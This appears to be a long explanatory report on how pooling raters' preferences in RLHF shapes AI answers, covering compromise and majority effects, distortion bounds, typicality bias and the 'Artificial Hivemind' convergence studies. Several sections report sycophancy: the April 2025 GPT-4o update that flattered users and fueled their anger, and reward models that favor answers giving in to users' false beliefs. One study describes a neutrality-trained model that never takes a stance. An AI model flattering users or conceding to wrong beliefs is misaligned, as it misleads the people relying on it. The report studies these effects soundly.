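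Their remedy was to have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range indicated that the two standards conflicted on that answer. In one version, judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32 to 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy in predicting which answers raters found helpful.

### A compromise that few people put first

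Suppose raters compare brief, middling and detailed explanations of a mortgage and rank them as follows.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | brief | middling | detailed |
| 45% | detailed | middling | brief |
| 5% | middling | brief | detailed |
| 5% | middling | detailed | brief |

Pooled training gives the middling answer the top score, even though only one rater in ten ranks it first. The middling answer beats the brief one by 55 to 45, because everyone who favors detail prefers middling to brief. It beats the detailed answer by the same margin, so its Borda count is 0.55. The brief and detailed answers tie with each other and lose to the middling one, so each has a count of 0.475.

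Whether this is a bad result depends on how much people value their second choice. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.3 and a third choice 0, the middling answer averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.37. Either extreme averages 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.465, about a quarter more. The middling answer has the highest average when a second choice is worth more than about 0.41. Raters would give the same rankings whether a second choice was worth more or less than that, so the scores would be the same too.

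Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support. Critics have long objected that it favors bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues call this effect "mediocrity promotion" and give an example with three equally large groups. One strongly favors long summaries, another strongly favors short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries are each a third more useful on average than medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. Their lead is tiny. Medium summaries win just 50.3 percent of comparisons with either long or short ones if raters choose as Bradley and Terry's formula predicts.

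Shirali and colleagues also found a compromise option winning in real survey data. Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from very likely to not at all likely. The third option won the Borda count, although it was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. The average of the three groups' estimated preferences, weighted by group size, favored the last option. A modest change in which options were compared changed the Borda winner. The respondents were describing their own plans, so the winning option wasn't imposed on anyone, but the same arithmetic applies when the options are an assistant's answers.

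### A majority's taste given to everyone

A compromise wins in the mortgage example because neither camp has a majority. If 60 percent had ranked the answers brief, middling, detailed and 40 percent the reverse, the brief answer would have won with a Borda count of 0.6, against 0.5 for the middling one and 0.4 for the detailed one.

In Gârbacea's example of a majority taste, 60 percent of raters prefer a direct answer and 40 percent prefer one with caveats. The direct answer leads by ln 1.5, or 0.41 points, which is a faithful record of the split. Once reinforcement learning has fully trained an assistant on such scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the result has an exact form:

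final probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / λ)

Here λ is the weight of the drift penalty. If λ is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer half the time, the odds in favor of the direct answer are exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The assistant then gives the direct answer 98 percent of the time, so the four in ten people who prefer the other answer almost never get it.

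How much training amplifies a small majority preference depends on the penalty's weight, λ. At λ = 1, the assistant would give the direct answer 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it, and at λ = 0.5 it would do so 69 percent of the time. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the direct answer only one time in a hundred, training with λ = 0.1 would raise the rate to 37 percent, and the majority would usually not get the answer it prefers. Training that stops early would end between the starting model's rate and the fully trained rate. A real reward model may also misestimate the gap between the two answers, since reward models are less well calibrated where raters disagree.

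When several raters judge the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's verdict and treat the rest as noise before fitting any scores, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 60/40 vote then enters the data as a win, just like a unanimous one. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. OpenAI usually has one rater judge each comparison, which at least preserves the split in opinion across many similar comparisons.

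Pooling can therefore cause two different problems. In the compromise example, nine in ten people get their second choice and hardly anyone gets their last. In the majority example, most people get exactly what they want, but a large minority does not. A developer can check for a compromise by looking for answers that few users dislike and few would pick first, and for a dominant majority by looking for groups whose ratings differ sharply. Even without either problem, pooling can spread a taste that nearly all raters share, such as typicality bias, the tendency to prefer familiar wording.

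The two effects can also combine. The assistant would produce the middling answer 79 percent of the time given the compromise example's scores, a drift penalty of 0.1, and a starting model that gives each length equally often.

### How much usefulness can be lost

The Pell Grant calculation assumes that people always choose what is better for them. In practice, people choose more consistently when more is at stake. The returning raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones. Choices therefore carry some information about how strong people's preferences are.

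If each student chose according to Bradley and Terry's formula, the low-income students would almost always vote for the grant information, and the high-income students would vote against it only 73 percent of the time. The grant information would lose by 58 to 42 instead of 80 to 20. If all students were ten times less decisive, it would win by 53 to 47. When voters are decisive, their votes don't show how much they care, because a person who gains ten units can't do more than vote for the same option every time.

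*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this model to study how much average usefulness pooled training can lose. It describes the reward model as the preferences of a "mythical" user, the single person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices. Training then serves this person instead of the real users. The paper measures the resulting loss as *distortion*, which is the best achievable average usefulness divided by the average usefulness that a training method delivers, for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of the best achievable average usefulness.

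In their model, an answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and a number β describes how decisive users are. At β = 5, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3 percent of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large, and about 2.5 at β = 5.

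The worst case resembles the Pell Grant. Suppose one answer has a value of 1 for 2.5 percent of users and 0 for everyone else, while every other answer has a value of 0 for that small group and 0.01 for everyone else. At β = 5, every comparison splits almost evenly, so nobody can tell from the votes which answer is special, although its average value is about 2.5 times as high as the others'. A high distortion can therefore reflect a large ratio between two small averages, here about 0.025 and 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1.

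RLHF without a drift penalty gives only the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most on the order of β² and, for decisive users, at least about β, which is roughly twice the unavoidable minimum. With a limit on drift, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Their proof uses three answers, which might be a worked example, an overview and a tax formula. Most users get full value from the worked example, a little from the overview and nothing from the formula, while a tiny minority wants only the formula.

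Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve the worked example, but the starting model almost never writes one. The overview and the formula both lose heavily to it, but the formula loses slightly less often because the minority always chooses it, so the formula scores higher than the overview. The drift limit prevents the assistant from learning to give the worked example, so it learns to give the formula instead. At β = 5, this can happen with a minority of 2.3 percent, even though the overview is more than eight times as useful on average. At β = 10, the overview can be more than 600 times as useful.

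Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use scores. It trains the assistant to win at least half of head-to-head votes against any other assistant that stays equally close to the starting model. Its worst-case distortion is as low as any method can achieve, but it would not settle either of the complaints above. Without a drift penalty, it always gives the answer that beats every other by majority vote, if one exists. It would therefore pick the middling mortgage explanation and the direct answer every time.

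Their exponential result depends on a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those the starting model tends to write, and they left open what happens without one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answered this for a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows in proportion to β times B, where B is a limit on the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. When the compared answers come from the starting model itself, distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

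| Method and setting | Worst-case distortion | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least (½ + o(1))β | Gölz and colleagues |
| Nash learning, with or without a drift limit | (½ + o(1))β | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF, no drift limit | between (1 − o(1))β and O(β²) | Gölz and colleagues |
| RLHF with a drift limit, comparisons unlike the starting model's answers | at least exp(Ω(β)) | Gölz and colleagues |
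| RLHF with capped scores, mismatch of up to B | about βB, apart from logarithmic factors | Oko and colleagues |
| RLHF with capped scores, no mismatch | O(β) | Oko and colleagues |

Here, o(1) is a quantity that approaches zero as β grows, O(β) is one that grows at most in proportion to β, and Ω(β) is one that grows at least in proportion to β.

The reply rules out the most alarming result for developers who have raters compare fresh answers from the model they are about to train. This reassurance applies less well to developers who reuse comparisons of other models' answers. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that when the compared answers come from the model being trained, the resulting assistant is "nearly as useful on average" as the best possible one. This overstates the bound, because even the best method can lose more than half the achievable usefulness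 at β = 5. But such losses are worst cases, and ordinary populations of users may be much easier to serve.

Average usefulness can be high even when some people are served very poorly. Suppose nine in ten users are beginners and the rest are bookkeepers. A simple explanation is worth 1 to each beginner and nothing to the bookkeepers, while a fuller explanation is worth 0.8 to everyone. The simple one has the higher average, 0.9, so a method with a perfect distortion of 1 has to choose it, and the bookkeepers get nothing. Someone who thinks the fuller explanation is the better choice rejects average usefulness as the goal, and that objection can't be answered with a theorem about distortion.

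### What it helps to know about raters

Shirali and colleagues prove that, without a record of who made each choice, no method can reliably learn which answers have the highest average value, even if choices reflect the strength of people's preferences as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. They then ask how much a developer would gain by keeping such a record.

Just knowing that the same person made two choices can help distinguish indifferent raters from camps with firm preferences. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much preferences vary and correct the training formula. The correction is approximate, but in a small simulation it moved a model away from a middling answer and toward the answers with the highest average value.

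The correction can be exact if one rater of every type judges every pair and the developer trains only on pairs where all the raters agree. This works because the strength of each type's preference affects how likely each unanimous verdict is. Suppose one type prefers detailed answers by two points and another prefers brief ones by one point. The chance that both choose detail is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24 percent, and the chance that both choose brevity is 0.12 × 0.73, or 9 percent. Among unanimous verdicts, the odds in favor of detail are e to 1, which corresponds to the one-point difference in strength between the two preferences.

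However, the method discards the other 68 percent of cases, in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no exact method that trains the assistant directly on choices can use those cases. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, but this requires more training and storage, as do other methods that keep groups separate.

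To measure the benefit, the researchers simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and relabeled a public dataset with those users' choices. A reward model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the true average preference on 89.6 percent of test pairs, compared with 93.9 percent for one trained on unanimous choices. For assistants trained directly on choices, the figures were 67.4 and 71.7 percent. Both gains, of 4.3 points, are useful but modest, given that the researchers built in strong disagreement and knew every rater's type.

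### When several answers are acceptable

Forcing raters to choose can exaggerate how much they disagree. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, 1957 is a reasonable answer, since Malaya became independent that year. So is 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater who has to pick one marks the other as worse, even if both seem fine to them.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let people accept as many answers as they liked. Twenty Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work, with three people judging the same three answers to each prompt. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two of the answers were each accepted by a majority. For a prompt about speaking Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted an answer giving pragmatic career advice, and two also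 accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business norms. Keeping only the most accepted answer would discard the second answer.

Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The headline figure is therefore mainly evidence that people are fairly lenient when they don't have to choose between answers, not that particular answers had hidden support.

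That leniency weakens both complaints about pooling. On any single answer, people who get a compromise or somebody else's favorite lose little if they would have accepted it anyway. Chua and colleagues also overstate what the reward model discards when they equate pooled training with picking one winner. A reward model scores every answer, and two that raters like equally well get nearly equal scores. The loss happens later, when training turns small differences in score into large differences in how often the assistant gives each answer. If the assistant starts out giving two acceptable answers equally often and raters prefer one of them 55 to 45, training with a drift penalty of 0.1 makes it give that one 88 percent of the time.

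## Whether preference training makes answers blander

Pooled training can produce a bland answer as a compromise between raters who want different things. It could also produce one when nearly all raters share a slight preference for conventional wording, because training can turn that preference into a strong habit, just as it turns a 55 to 45 split into near-certainty.

### Raters' taste for familiar wording

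Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this shared taste "typicality bias" in *Verbalized Sampling*. They expected to find it because psychologists have long known that people like things they have encountered before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. They measured familiarity by the probability a pretrained model gives to each successive fragment of an answer. Conventional wording gets high probabilities because it is common in the model's training data.

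Researchers looked for a bias toward typical answers in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, an answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had the higher helpfulness score about 59 percent of the time. The result was nearly the same whether they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B or GLM 4.5, both pretrained models.

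In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer won 54 to 62 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers could not match those pairs for correctness, and because GPT-4 picked the winners in one dataset.

Even in HelpSteer, some of the effect may have other causes, such as clarity and length, which the test did not adjust for. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. The later words of a long answer are usually easier to predict because the model has more context, and raters often favor longer answers.

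### How training magnifies the bias

Zhang and colleagues assume that an answer's score is its real quality plus a bonus for typicality:

score = quality + α × ln(starting probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the starting probability is how likely the model was to write that answer before preference training. Putting this score into the formula for a fully trained assistant, where λ is again the weight of the drift penalty, gives

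final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/λ) × exp(quality / λ)

Among equally good answers, the quality term is the same and cancels. Training then raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/λ, which is above 1 whenever raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose the starting model chooses between two equally good story openings, using the familiar one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Raising both probabilities to the power of 3 makes the odds 0.6³ to 0.4³, or 0.216 to 0.064, so the familiar opening then appears 77 percent of the time. Rarer choices lose far more. An opening that was one twelfth as common as the favorite becomes 1/1,728 as common.

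The derivation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with Llama using the average log-probability per fragment, but the formula uses the total log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 200 fragments, the α in the formula should therefore be 200 times smaller. With a drift penalty of 0.1, the power would be 6.7 for a one-fragment answer but only 1.03 for a 200-fragment story. The measured bias could easily explain why a model asked to name a US state keeps choosing California or Texas. It looks too weak to explain formulaic stories, unless the reward model amplifies it or the drift penalty is much smaller.

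More data would not remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the raters' own choices reflect the bias.

### Asking for less typical answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which changes only the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, with the probability of each. If training has pushed the model toward the most typical reply to any request, a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but a request for a range of jokes gets a varied set, because that is the most typical reply to such a request. The user can also ask for answers with probabilities below 10 percent, which makes the results even less conventional.

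In one test, the model continued a story from the words "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, it wrote three times about a woman named Elara who vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind the turntables.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the method made sets of answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied on an automatic measure. People who rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) also saw more variety.

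| Task | Ordinary prompt | Request for several | Request for several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain from Verbalized Sampling came from asking for several at once. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on factual questions with many valid answers, Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. With GPT-4o and up to 50 answers per question, the plain request covered 90 percent of the possible answers, compared with 84 percent when the request also asked for probabilities.

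The method takes more computing time, and smaller models wrote somewhat worse with it. Still, it shows that a trained assistant can produce unconventional answers that it would rarely give by default. It doesn't show why the conventional answer is the default, since the prompt could work equally well whatever the cause.

### Hedging, wording and tone

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counted hedges in the output of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model that answers questions about images, before and after preference training. Across three tests, uses of "appears to" and its variants rose from 798 to 1,681, and uses of "seems to" rose from 100 to 407. "Possibly" rose only from 481 to 593. Another language model supplied the ratings used for the training pairs, so the hedging reflects that model's preferences rather than an average of people's.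 Some of the hedging may also have been justified, because the tests check whether a model describes things that are not in the picture.

People's choices seem to have influenced which words AI models use. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examined words that AI systems use more often than people do. Almost all of them were more frequent in the output of Llama's instruction-trained version than in its pretrained version's, and human evaluators in an experiment favored them. Typicality bias doesn't explain this well, because words that people use less often than AI does are unlikely to be the most familiar choices. The paper suggests that evaluators skimming unfamiliar text may take certain words as signs of quality.

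These habits can change from one model to the next. An updated version of *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that marked earlier GPT models. When GPT-5 revises scientific abstracts, "delve" appears less often than in the human-written originals.

The most detailed evidence on tone comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its activity as it processed the stories. From these recordings they derived an "emotion vector" for each emotion, a pattern of activity that accompanies text about that emotion. They do not claim that the model feels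 anything.

They then measured how active each vector was just before an answer began, in the pretrained model and the finished one. Post-training (everything Anthropic did after pretraining) made vectors such as brooding, reflective and gloomy more active. It made playful, exuberant and enthusiastic less active, but also spiteful and obstinate. The shift was similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90.

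A model's tone can become more restrained without becoming blander. When a user called the assistant basically perfect, the pretrained model replied that it was flattered and was always learning. The finished model replied that the praise wasn't accurate and made it "a bit uncomfortable". Another user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The pretrained model gently raised a concern but also spoke of "maintaining our special connection", while the finished model called the isolation a warning sign. In both examples, the finished model's answer is less cheerful and takes a clearer position. The researchers suggest that training may have steered the model away from both flattery and hostility. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of raters' choices from that of the rest of post-training, so it is not evidence about averaging in particular.

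### The update that flattered

In April 2025, users' pooled approval helped produce an unrestrained assistant. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company wrote that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. In this early assessment, the ratings were one of several causes.

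The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had flagged flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

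OpenAI then began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over personality or honesty problems even if users' ratings were good, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A copy of that statement on Longterm Wiki also includes the remark that "a single default can't capture every preference" among 500 million weekly users.

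### What decides between caution and flattery

Flattery can please a varied population because it adapts to each user. If one person writes, "I'm taking a variable-rate mortgage because rates always fall in the end," and another writes the opposite, an assistant can please both by agreeing with each. The reward model scores each answer together with the request, so it can learn to reward agreement whatever the user's view is. But if both people only ask which kind of mortgage to choose, the assistant has no view to agree with, and listing the merits of each kind is less likely to displease either person than recommending one. Training on averaged approval therefore probably favors flattery when a request reveals what the user wants to hear and caution when it doesn't.

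*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general condition. A little training makes a behavior more common if, among the answers the starting model might write to a request, those that show the behavior score higher on average than those that don't. Under heavier training, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. The result holds for any behavior, so it applies to hedging as well as agreement. For the same scores, the rarer a behavior was before training, the rarer it remains afterward.

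To measure how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, the researchers used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that gave in to the user and 64 that kept to the facts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that gave in had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the researchers then generated several new answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, giving in became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

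Who does the rating may also matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they are more likely to hold any mistaken belief the prompt contains. They have not tested this, but it would fit the GPT-4o episode. ChatGPT users rate their own conversations, whereas the InstructGPT contractors mostly judged answers to other people's requests and were instructed to reward humility.

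Reducing flattery can also make a model less warm. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the happy, loving or calm vectors in Claude, its answers became more flattering. Weakening them reduced flattery but made the answers harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally disagreed politely and suggested a way to check, but with the loving vector strengthened, it called the paintings "a profound gift". A developer that trains hard against this kind of answer may get a cooler assistant even if no rater asked for one.

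### Other causes of cautious and conventional answers

Much of the shift toward conventional answers happens before preference training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems by Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Variety was 45 percent in the pretrained model, 21 percent after the model had learned to imitate example answers, and 11 percent after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the variety, but imitation removed 24 percentage points while preference training removed 10.

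*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found an even smaller role for preference training. The study collected 1,389 very short stories from successive versions of two small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how predictable each story was to a pretrained model from the other family. After the imitation stage, OLMo-2's stories were 9 percent less surprising per fragment than those of its pretrained version, and Zephyr's were 25 percent less. After preference training, the figures were 7 and 24 percent, so by this measure the stories became no more conventional. They did move further toward a style that each family's own finished model could easily predict.

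The same study tested whether models that grade other models spread a preference for predictable text. Trained judges chose the more predictable of two stories as the better one slightly more often than their pretrained versions did. The increase was below one percentage point, though the data could not rule out an increase of about five points for the most dissimilar pairs. Training also made the judges more sensitive to a story's length and unreliable at assessing creativity. One of Zephyr's judges rated a story's words in scrambled order as more creative than the story itself 87 percent of the time.

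Models often imitate examples written by other models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, another open model, across 15 tasks. One version imitated about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. This stage removed 62 percent of the pretrained model's variety of meaning, and preference training removed only another 4 points. A second version, which imitated a broader mix of sources, was 38 percent below the pretrained model after imitation, and preference training removed another 23 points. The comparison is imperfect because the second version was built from the first one after its imitation stage, and regained some variety during its own. Still, it suggests that what a model imitates affects how much variety is left for preference training to remove.

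That loss came with better writing, at least according to a GPT model used as a judge, which picked both finished versions' stories over the pretrained model's more than 97 percent of the time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation does not always narrow a model's outputs and can leave them more varied than the training examples, depending on the model and the data.

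Developers can also require neutrality. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained to take no side, which served as a comparison for a method of reducing flattery. Its training pairs ranked any answer that a judging model had labeled neutral above any other answer. The resulting model gave neutral answers 45 percent of the time on one set of prompts and 96 percent on another, and the researchers reported that never taking a stance led to other, "extremely undesirable" behavior. The training produced the noncommittal answers that critics blame on the average user, but it did so with a single rule and without averaging raters' tastes.

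Companies train commercial assistants using both such rules and people's approval. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like an answer, and agreement with its published guidelines, among other things, when choosing reward signals. Concern for reputation may add to the caution, since a company whose assistant talks to hundreds of millions of people has good reason to keep it from taking sides in public controversies. That motive is hard to isolate because it would work through the same guidelines and rater instructions as safety does. A direct test would compare two assistants trained on the same choices, one with the neutrality rules and one without.

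### Whether better raters would help

If raters' tastes make answers conventional, one proposed remedy is to hire raters with better taste. A commenter on *Ideas for benchmarking LLM creativity*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, suggested paying professional editors or literary talent scouts for large numbers of judgments of fiction and poetry. Gwern replied that people's tastes really do differ, so a different panel would only change whose lowest common denominator the model was trained on. In Gwern's view, only a panel of one, the current user, would solve the problem.

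On average, experts and general readers prefer very different writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers to compare human and AI excerpts. When the AI had received only a prompt, the trained readers strongly favored the human writing on quality. The general readers leaned toward the AI, choosing its excerpts in 50 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar pattern across earlier studies. Average readers preferred AI writing even to that of top writers, while literary experts preferred the work of professional writers.

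The trained readers also agreed with one another much more. Their agreement on writing quality was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A panel of experts might therefore teach a model something fairly definite, such as avoiding clichés, with less compromise between conflicting tastes. This supports the commenter, but a model trained to please experts could easily please most readers less, which supports Gwern's point about whose average it is.

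Changing the text a model learns from can narrow the gap without a new panel. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 83 percent of the time when the AI had worked from a prompt. That fell to 38 percent when the AI had been trained further on a particular author's books. Among general readers, the preference for human writing fell from 44 to 31 percent, so both groups ended up favoring the AI. The researchers suggest that the training removed clichés and overly ornamental language. The training targeted one author's style, so it is closer to Gwern's panel of one than to a larger or better-qualified pool. But the study used literary excerpts, and familiar wording may be more useful to someone trying to understand a mortgage.

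## Whether AI answers are becoming alike

Twenty house-hunters who ask the same assistant to write a letter to a seller may get similar letters because the model repeats itself. If they use assistants from different companies, their letters will be alike only if the models have converged on similar answers. If they write their own drafts and have an assistant polish them, their styles may become more uniform even though the content is still theirs.

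The evidence that individual models repeat themselves is much stronger than the evidence that different models are growing more alike. Researchers call this repetition *mode collapse*, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. A collapsed model can produce many different outputs but nearly always produces one of the same few.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar content. Researchers treat each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

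similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in a and b, and |a| is the length of arrow a. If each text were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0. The similarity of a set of answers is usually the average over all pairs. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs.

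The scale has no natural point at which two texts count as "the same". Any two letters about buying a house mention a house, a seller and an offer, so they will score well above zero no matter who wrote them. A score of 0.8 is a sign of convergence only if answers that haven't converged usually score lower. Researchers could compare the score with those of answers to unrelated requests, answers that express different ideas, or answers written by different people, and their choice largely determines how alarming the result looks.

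### The Artificial Hivemind

In the best-known study, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail, and each model answered each request 50 times. For 79 percent of the pairs of model and request, the average similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8.

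Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to describe a line of iPhone cases.

For the paper's main illustration, the 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the answers formed two visible groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

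Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 newer models and 2,150 answers shared by Jiang's team. They found that the two groups were partly a product of the two-dimensional map. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation. When they applied three clustering methods to the original answers, two methods found four or five groups and the third found more than 40.

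They also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. An answer could offer several metaphors. In 750 answers from the newer models, 80.5 percent used a river and 13.6 percent used a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers. In the original team's answers, 90.2 percent used a river and 3.3 percent used weaving.

So there were not two clusters, but the correction hardly makes the models look more original. One way to see this is to calculate the *effective number* of ideas, the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety:

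effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each idea's share. Two equally common metaphors would give 2. The newer models' answers gave 6.2 when the count included every comparison, but some answers were menus of several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number was 1.9, and 85 percent of them used the river. Time was an unusually favorable example for the hivemind argument, however. Of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least variety within each model.

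The rarer metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models relied on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes, but their rarer outputs included many unusual poems.

### What counts as too similar

*Artificial Hivemind* uses the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as its reference point. All of those pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, and the current version of the paper describes them only as a guide to the scale. Nearly any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher, because both stay on topic.

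Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. In the original study, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas.

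This remaining difference shows that models often repeat an idea, but not that they repeat ideas more than people would. Any group of writers will sometimes choose the same metaphor, and a comparison containing only different ideas excludes those coincidences. "Time is a river" goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model that keeps writing it might be accurately reflecting human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but discarded them because they suspected that most came from AI.

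Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared AI answers with human ones from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train chatbots. They chose 30 requests in each of 13 languages, most with about three human answers. They then had 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answer each request 50 times.

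The table combines results from the three studies. They used the same embedding model but different requests, so small differences between rows from different studies mean little.

| Answers compared | Typical similarity | Result from |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different ideas from models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
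| Same request, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same request, different models | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Same request, one model repeatedly | 0.81 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same request, one model repeatedly | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

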